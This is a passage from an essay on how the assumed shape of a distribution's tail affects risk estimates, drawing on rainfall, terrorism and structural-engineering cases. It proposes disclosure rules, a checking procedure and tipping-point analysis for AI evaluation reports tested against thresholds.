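P(X > x) = 1 − exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ and σ set the location and scale, and ξ is the tail index. A Gumbel distribution has ξ = 0, so an analyst who fits one decides in advance how heavy the tail is.

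*Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) reports that, before 1999, simple extreme value methods gave no particular cause for concern about rainfall in Venezuela. In December of that year, more than 410 mm fell in one day, almost three times the previous record.

To illustrate how the choice of tail could hide such a risk, suppose the median annual maximum is 50 mm and the 50-year level is 140 mm. The table gives four curves through those two points.

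| Tail index ξ | 100-year level | Return period of 410 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gumbel) | 158 mm | 2 million years |
| 0.1 | 162 mm | 29,000 years |
| 0.2 | 167 mm | 5,000 years |
| 0.3 | 172 mm | 1,800 years |

The four curves differ little at the 100-year storm that a planner would design drains for, but 410 mm of rain is about a thousand times as likely with ξ = 0.3 as with ξ = 0. Fifty annual maxima would determine ξ only to within about ±0.2, so they could seldom rule out both a Gumbel tail and a moderately heavy one. With equal weights on the four curves, the return period for 410 mm is about 5,200 years, because the heaviest tail again contributes most of the average probability.

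Later analyses of the actual records reached a similar conclusion about the risk. *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling* (*Journal of Hydrology*, 2003) uses a Bayesian analysis that accounts for uncertainty in prediction and variation in the rainfall process. It gives the 1999 event a "sizeable probability" and concludes that planners could have anticipated such an event within a reasonably short time. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2006) extended the approach to rainfall in Puerto Rico and lake levels in Nicaragua, and urged regional planners to adopt it.

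These analysts already knew how much rain had fallen, which weakens their claim that it was foreseeable. An analyst in 1998 would have had to allow for a heavy tail without knowing that one was needed. The return period for one day's rain also didn't fully measure the danger, because heavy rain on successive days made the disaster worse.

### The chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next deadliest terrorist attack in a database covering 1968 to 2007. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether such an attack was a statistical outlier or was reasonably likely given the pattern of smaller attacks.

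One study removed the New York attack from its database of 13,274 deadly attacks, then fitted a power law, a lognormal and a stretched exponential to the attacks that killed at least ten people. To allow for sampling error, it refitted each distribution to thousands of resampled datasets. A likelihood-ratio test did not distinguish the power law from the lognormal (p = 0.78) or from the stretched exponential (p = 0.44).

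For the forecasts, they put the New York attack back into the data and considered three possible numbers of deadly attacks per year.

| Tail | At least one in 1968–2007 (90% interval) | 2012–2021, with 400 attacks a year | With 2,000 a year | With 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

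Clauset and Woodard suggested calling an event statistically unlikely if its probability is below 1%. The historical probability was far above that under all three tails, so the conclusion that 9/11 was not an outlier did not depend on which tail was used. The three tails gave similar answers partly because the threshold was only about five times the next largest observation, although their probabilities for a single attack differed by a factor of three.

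The data would have been much less useful to an insurer that needed the forecast to within a few percentage points. Even for that insurer, the number of attacks affected the forecast more than the choice of tail did. The forecast ranges from 19% to 46% across the distributions if there are 2,000 attacks a year, and from 12% to 94% under the power law as the number of attacks changes.

The estimate also depended on how the researchers grouped the attacks. When they fitted a separate power law for each type of weapon, the estimated historical probability rose from 30% to 56%, above the 11–35% range they give as their main result. A single smooth curve can therefore hide a mixture of different kinds of event, much as a common type of query can hide a rare and more dangerous one. When the researchers chose the start of the tail separately for each resampled dataset, the estimate was 35%, with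 an interval of 18% to 67%.

The comment *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects that attacks do not arrive at a steady rate. In the data, deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. The comment suggests a forecasting method in which the rate can drift and return towards its average.

Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, emphasise how smooth the worldwide distribution of attack sizes is, even though each attack depends on particular circumstances. They think this regularity may allow accurate estimates of large events from much smaller ones. Their evidence for accuracy came from fitting a power law to synthetic data that followed one. This shows that the method works when the assumed shape is right, but the real data left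 open whether it was.

The outcome of one decade can't settle that question either. Suppose there were 2,000 attacks a year. A decade without another attack on this scale would favour the lognormal over the power law by only 1.5 to 1, while a decade with at least one would favour the power law by 2.4 to 1. (These ratios are calculated from the forecasts in the table.)

Clauset and Woodard chose not to combine the three estimates because, unlike Draper, they worried that an average could hide the uncertainty about the tail and make the intervals too narrow.

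### Fixing the distribution by convention

Structural engineers face a similar problem when they calculate how likely a building is to collapse. *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*, a study of Europe's main design standard, found that calculated reliability was "strongly dependent upon the statistical models adopted", as well as on the formula used to combine loads.

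The sensitivity analyses in *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* also show that some permitted formulas can fall short of the recommended target, especially when material strength varies a lot.

If engineers could each choose their own distribution, their failure probabilities would not be comparable. Suppose the largest load on a beam each year has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. One engineer assumes a normal distribution and designs a beam that fails at a load of 195, which gives an annual failure probability of one in a million. Another assumes a Gumbel distribution and designs a stronger beam that fails at 230, but calculates a probability of 1 in 7,400. The stronger beam's calculated failure probability is more than 130 times as high, even though it would be the lower of the two if both engineers used the same distribution, whether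 normal or Gumbel.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) deals with this by fixing the types of distribution in advance. In *Reliability*, a chapter of its model code, JCSS tells engineers to calculate failure probabilities from standardized types of distribution and to treat uncertainty about models and data in a standardized way. Engineers may use another type in special situations, but they must test it on representative data.

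The convention lets engineers compare designs, but it doesn't make the calculated probabilities accurate. A calculated risk of one in a million is closer to a score than to a prediction of how often beams will fail. Engineers can still use it to check that a new design is at least as safe as older ones that have performed well, as long as they calculate both risks in the same way. Mantel and Bryan's fixed slope and the regulators' straight line are conventions of the same kind.

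METR's logistic curve can serve a similar purpose, since fitting it to every AI system makes their time horizons easier to compare. The curve gives less support to a claim that a system has passed ten hours, unless whoever set that threshold had the logistic estimate in mind. Comparisons can also go wrong if the systems fail in different ways, as the effect of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks showed.

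### Where AI evaluation differs

AI evaluators can often collect the observations that these other analysts lacked. A hydrologist studying annual maximums gets one new observation a year, and terrorism researchers can only study attacks that have happened. An evaluator can draw 10,000 responses to one request, as Angell and colleagues did, or write harder tasks when a system begins to pass the existing ones. This is like testing an O-ring at 31 °F in a laboratory instead of extrapolating from curves fitted to warmer launches.

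The advantage is smaller when the measurement involves people. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues produced only nine successes on its main outcome. Evaluators also cannot generate the behaviour of future attackers on demand.

AI systems also change much faster than the climate or the biology of mice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 within about nine months. If time horizons double every four months, an estimate that takes eight months to produce and publish is out of date by a factor of four. None of METR's reasonable alternative curves changed a recent estimate by that much.

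The tail is easier to estimate for a single version of an AI model, however, than in any of the four cases. If the developer keeps the model and its settings fixed, the probability of each response to a given query stays the same, and an evaluator can keep sampling until the estimate is precise. The number of queries can still change, as the frequency of terrorist attacks did. Even with the same tail, ten times as many queries would produce ten times as many harmful responses on average.

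Evaluators could also test whether a tail's shape carries over from one model version to the next by fitting it to the old version and checking its forecasts on the new one. Clauset and Woodard report some such stability in terrorist attacks, where the power-law pattern persisted for 40 years, although its exponent varied somewhat. For AI systems, the test would need large samples, because a single model's estimated tail index varied so much across cut-offs in Zhou's data.

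## What evaluation reports should disclose and how to check it

Structural engineers can compare failure probabilities because a model code specifies which distributions to use. AI evaluators have no such convention, so readers need to know which distribution an evaluator assumed and whether a different one would have reversed the conclusion about the threshold. A developer could arguably comply with the main European rules without disclosing either.

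### What rules and standards ask for

Those rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over a model. Developers who sign the Code must normally report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model and justify accepting its systemic risks.

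The justification must include a "safety margin" that allows for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the assessment. The Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example. Developers must also describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs.

None of these requirements mentions the shape of a distribution. The Code refers to probability distributions only as one format for estimates, alongside risk scores, risk matrices and time ranges. Evaluations must have "internal validity", which developers may show through "large enough sample sizes" and by "measuring statistical significance and statistical power". These methods address sampling error but not the choice of distribution.

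A regulator could still read the requirements as covering the assumed shape of the tail. If a heavier tail that fits the data would reverse the conclusion, the margin should allow for that uncertainty. The point at which the conclusion reverses is also a condition under which the justification fails, although the requirements' wording on such conditions more naturally fits events after release.

Developers must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Random samples help a regulator judge whether the scoring was sensible, but they provide little information about the tail. If 1 response in 500 scores above 20, five random responses have a 1% chance of including one, and a sample of 1,000 would still include none 14% of the time. The AI Office would learn more about the tail from the 20 highest-scoring responses.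 Outsiders may see much less, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises a February 2026 report. It warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may "rely on implicit assumptions", and argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The report separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain.

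NIST demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model for estimating accuracy on the wider population. The model treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw. Analysts usually assume that these draws come from a normal distribution, which is an assumption about the distribution's shape. NIST acknowledges that such models need more assumptions than a simple average but also give evaluators some ways to check those assumptions. The summary covers average accuracy, which depends little on the tail, and does not discuss rare failures.

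NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a separate draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as voluntary practices in three stages, the last of which is analyzing and reporting results.

In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) built on that draft. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The paper advises evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, consider statistical power, and document each change they make while refining a test. Such records would help readers see whether an evaluator chose a curve after looking at the results. But the guidance excludes the interpretation of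 results. It also excludes uplift studies, tests of safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, all of which can be used to judge whether a threshold has been crossed.

STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting evaluations in documents such as system cards, started with chemical and biological benchmarks. To meet it, developers must disclose enough about their tests, and about how the results informed decisions, for outsiders to judge them.

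NUREG-1855, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separates uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about the model itself. Analysts who follow it identify the assumptions that could change a decision and test reasonable alternatives. Navaie cites it as an example of replacing a single best estimate with explicit uncertainty analysis. In the earlier severity example, an evaluator using this approach would include the lognormal among the assumptions to test.

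### What developers and METR disclose

Researchers often acknowledge uncertainty without measuring it. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Only one person coded the pilot, so these rates are rough. In a separate audit, eight papers scored near zero on structured uncertainty accounting, which includes a register of uncertainties and a quantified statement of the remaining risk.

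Anthropic's 2026 reports have similar gaps. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the range, median and mean of 16 staff members' productivity gains but not the individual answers. Those would have fitted on one line and let readers see how much the mean depended on one or two very large gains. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain but, according to Redwood Research, disclosed almost nothing about the survey behind it.

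METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions discloses much more. It opens with a table of five sources of uncertainty and the likely size of most of their effects, and its appendix shows how the alternative curves fit 20 AI systems. METR also reports that when it added noise to the task lengths, the local regression sometimes never crossed 50% and so gave no time horizon. The comparison includes a Weibull curve that an outsider, Gus Hamilton, had tried on METR's data, which shows how releasing data can add alternatives that an evaluator might not have considered.

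METR does not specify in advance which alternatives it would consider reasonable, and the author warns that some of them may contain mistakes. The note also has no threshold, so it doesn't report whether one was crossed or at what point that conclusion would reverse.

### A checking procedure

An evaluator could provide the missing information in seven steps.

1. Name every assumed shape and where it enters the analysis, such as the spread of scores across responses, the response curve over task length, or the sampling error of an average.
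2. State the threshold, the highest exceedance probability that is tolerable, and the safety margin.
3. Before seeing the results, choose the alternative shapes and a rule for turning their separate verdicts into one.
4. Fit each alternative, and tabulate its exceedance probability, its verdict and how well it fits.
5. Report how many observations lie near the threshold and how many lie beyond it.
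6. Calculate the tipping point, which is how far the main assumption must change before the verdict reverses.
7. Release enough data for someone else to repeat the analysis.

The margin in step 2 should be a number. In the severity example, the lognormal puts 0.0011 of scores above 20, which is below the limit of 0.002 by a factor of 1.8. With a twofold margin, the system would therefore fail even under the lognormal. Covering the possibility of a log-logistic tail would take a margin of about 4 at a threshold of 20, but about 170 at a threshold of 100, so a margin that is adequate at one threshold may be far too small at another. (All calculations on the severity example are again illustrative.)

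The alternatives in step 3 should include at least one tail lighter than the main curve, one heavier tail, and a mixture in which a small share of the responses comes from a separate, more severe group. One possible rule is to clear the system only if it is within tolerance under every alternative that passes a stated test of fit. Zhou's five gates are an example of conditions fixed before the main results.

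Readers can use the counts in step 5 to judge how much of the verdict comes from observation. In a sample of 1,000, the lognormal predicts about 9 scores above 10 and 1 above 20, while the log-logistic predicts about 15 and 4. If a report mentions only one score beyond the threshold, its verdict depends mainly on the fitted curve.

Evaluators often have good reasons not to publish everything in step 7, since responses may contain dangerous information and developers might train on published test questions. The scores are usually much safer to release. A file listing each response's severity score and prompt group would let outsiders refit all the curves. If even that is too sensitive, the sample size and a few quantiles would let them repeat calculations like those in the severity example. Navaie proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels to balance openness against the need to protect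 dangerous information and commercial confidentiality.

### Finding the tipping point

Statisticians use tipping-point analysis in clinical trials when patients drop out and their outcomes are missing. They assume steadily worse values for the missing outcomes until the treatment's apparent benefit disappears, then ask whether outcomes that bad are plausible.

For a threshold verdict, the evaluator can make the tail steadily heavier instead. Suppose the logarithms of the severity scores follow a Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution. The t-distribution has heavier tails when ν is small and approaches the normal as ν grows. If the median stays at 1 and the 95th percentile at 5, the probability of a score above 20 is

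P(T > t₉₅ × ln 20/ln 5)

where T follows the t-distribution and t₉₅ is its 95th percentile. With 24 degrees of freedom, t₉₅ is 1.711. Multiplying it by ln 20/ln 5, or 1.861, gives 3.185, and the probability that T exceeds this is 0.00199.

| Degrees of freedom | Excess kurtosis of the log scores | Probability of a score above 20 | Verdict at 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (lognormal) | 0 | 0.0011 | Within tolerance |
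| 50 | 0.13 | 0.0015 | Within tolerance |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.0018 | Within tolerance |
| 24 | 0.30 | 0.00199 | Within tolerance |
| 23 | 0.32 | 0.00204 | Over tolerance |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.0022 | Over tolerance |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.0035 | Over tolerance |

The verdict reverses when the t-distribution's degrees of freedom (ν) drop from 24 to 23. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with the normal, is 6/(ν − 4) for a t-distribution, or about 0.3 where the verdict reverses. The log scores have an excess kurtosis of 0 under the lognormal and 1.2 under the log-logistic, so on this measure the verdict reverses only about a quarter of the way from the lognormal to the log-logistic.

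A departure from normality this small, an excess kurtosis of 0.3, is hard to detect. In a sample of n scores from a normal distribution, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is roughly √(24/n). With 200 scores, the standard error is 0.35, which is larger than the departure. With 1,000 scores, the departure is about two standard errors, and a test would detect it no more than about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 2,000 scores.

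Even if the data ruled out the log-logistic, the verdict could still be wrong, because many tails between the two distributions also put the system over the limit. A table that listed only those two distributions would omit these intermediate tails.

The tipping point depends on the threshold and the limit as well as the data. At a threshold of 100 with a limit of 1 in 100,000, the verdict reverses at about 41 degrees of freedom, and roughly 3,600 scores are needed for the departure from the lognormal to reach two standard errors. If the limit of 1 in 500 applied to scores above 50 instead of 20, the verdict would not reverse until the degrees of freedom fell to between five and six. A tail that heavy would usually be visible in 200 scores, so the evaluator could defend a verdict of "within tolerance".

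If log scores follow a t-distribution, the scores have an infinite mean for any finite number of degrees of freedom. This method is therefore reasonable for varying the probability of exceeding a moderate threshold, but useless for testing a conclusion about an average.

The evaluator should also look for tipping points that don't come from a smooth change in the tail. Suppose the lognormal is right for most queries, but a rare kind of query always produces a score above 20. If 1 in 1,100 queries is of this kind, the system reaches its limit, but 40% of samples of 1,000 queries would include none of them.

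The same method works on published figures. METR's correction for noise in task lengths lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. As an illustration, on the exponential curve that the correction assumes, noise with 40% of the estimated variance would lower the horizon to 10 hours, and noise with 2.4 times the estimated variance would lower it to 4 hours. Given how uncertain METR is about the correction, a claim that the system has passed 10 hours is fragile, much more so than a claim that it has passed 4 hours.

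### Objections to the procedure

An evaluator could choose alternatives that all give the desired answer. A developer might include only light tails, while a critic might include one so heavy that no system could pass. Fixing the list in advance helps, but the list can still be biased. A tipping point is harder to manipulate because it covers every degree of change instead of a few chosen curves. The evaluator still chooses what to vary, as the rare queries in the severity example show, so the best protection is to release the data and let others try their own changes.

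Long tables can also make the main result hard to find. Most readers need only the verdict, the tipping point, and whether the data can rule out a change that large. For the severity example with 200 scores, two sentences would be enough: "The system is within tolerance if log scores are normal, but over it if their tails are as heavy as those of a t-distribution with 23 degrees of freedom. Our data cannot distinguish these cases." The table of alternatives can go in an appendix.

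Some verdicts rest on expert judgement rather than a fitted curve, so they can't be checked by substituting a different curve. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. That conclusion depended largely on assessments by a small number of experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. A report on such a verdict can disclose each expert's judgement, what would change it, and how many experts would have to change their minds to reverse the verdict.

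How far the experts' judgements depend on one another then plays a role similar to the shape of a tail. Suppose each of three experts has a 30% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, the chance is 30%. Nobody could tell these cases apart from three experts who agree, so a report should at least say whether they worked separately and saw the same evidence. (These figures are illustrative.)

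The most serious objection is that insisting on robustness could block every release. If the threshold is far enough from the data, some assumed tail will always reverse the verdict. Regulators could use this to delay a model indefinitely, and companies could use it to put off safeguards on the grounds that nobody has shown conclusively that the model is over the threshold.

A robustness check should count only the tail shapes that remain plausible given the data and any known mechanism. Many verdicts hold under all of those shapes. Clauset and Woodard's conclusion that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier held under all three tails they tried, and METR's figures support a 4-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 under every alternative examined earlier. Regulators and developers should also agree before the evaluation on what happens if the verdict is not robust. Otherwise, each side can argue for whichever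 default suits it.

### When the verdict does depend on the tail

The best option, if feasible, is to collect data at the threshold. For the severity example, this takes about 13,000 responses with an ordinary test or an average of 7,900 with a sequential one. At the higher threshold, where at most 1 response in 100,000 may score above 100, the evaluator would need about 300,000 responses with none scoring above 100. The lognormal system would pass this test 68% of the time. The log-logistic system would produce about 66 scores above 100 and would almost certainly fail.

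A test of that size needs an extremely accurate judge of severity. If an automated judge wrongly scored 1 response in 100,000 above 100, it would produce about three false alarms in 300,000 responses, and the lognormal system's chance of passing would fall to about 3%. Severe responses that the judge misses are a harder problem, because people can review the few responses it flags but not all the others. Collecting more data is also much slower when each observation is a person in an uplift trial.

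A developer can instead act as if the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The decision depends on how harmful each error would be. If failing to protect a model that has crossed the threshold is ten times as harmful as protecting one that has not, a developer should apply the safeguards whenever the probability of a crossing is above 1 in 11. In the severity example, giving the lognormal and the log-logistic equal weight makes that probability 50%, so the developer should apply them.

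Treating a threshold as crossed is harder at higher thresholds, because the safeguards usually cost more and may not exist yet. Doing so also reduces the incentive to measure, as the lack of a new planning trial for Opus 4.6 suggests.

Reporting the verdict as undetermined suits an independent evaluator because it does not have to decide whether to release the model. METR does something similar when it warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An undetermined verdict is more useful if the report states which observations would settle the question, what they would cost and when they could be available.

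A developer that has signed the European Commission's Code may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If a result is "undetermined" because of an open question about the tail, the developer has to gather more evidence, strengthen safeguards or restrict access.

Monitoring a system's responses while access is restricted can provide evidence about whether it exceeds the limit. In 100,000 responses, the lognormal predicts about 110 scores above 20 and the log-logistic predicts about 410. A system exactly at the limit would produce about 200, give or take 14. The developer could widen access if the count stayed well below 200 and withdraw the system if it did not. Early users may ask different questions from later ones, so the developer would have to keep counting as access widened. This approach is acceptable only for harms that society can tolerate a few hundred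 times, which excludes help with building a biological weapon.
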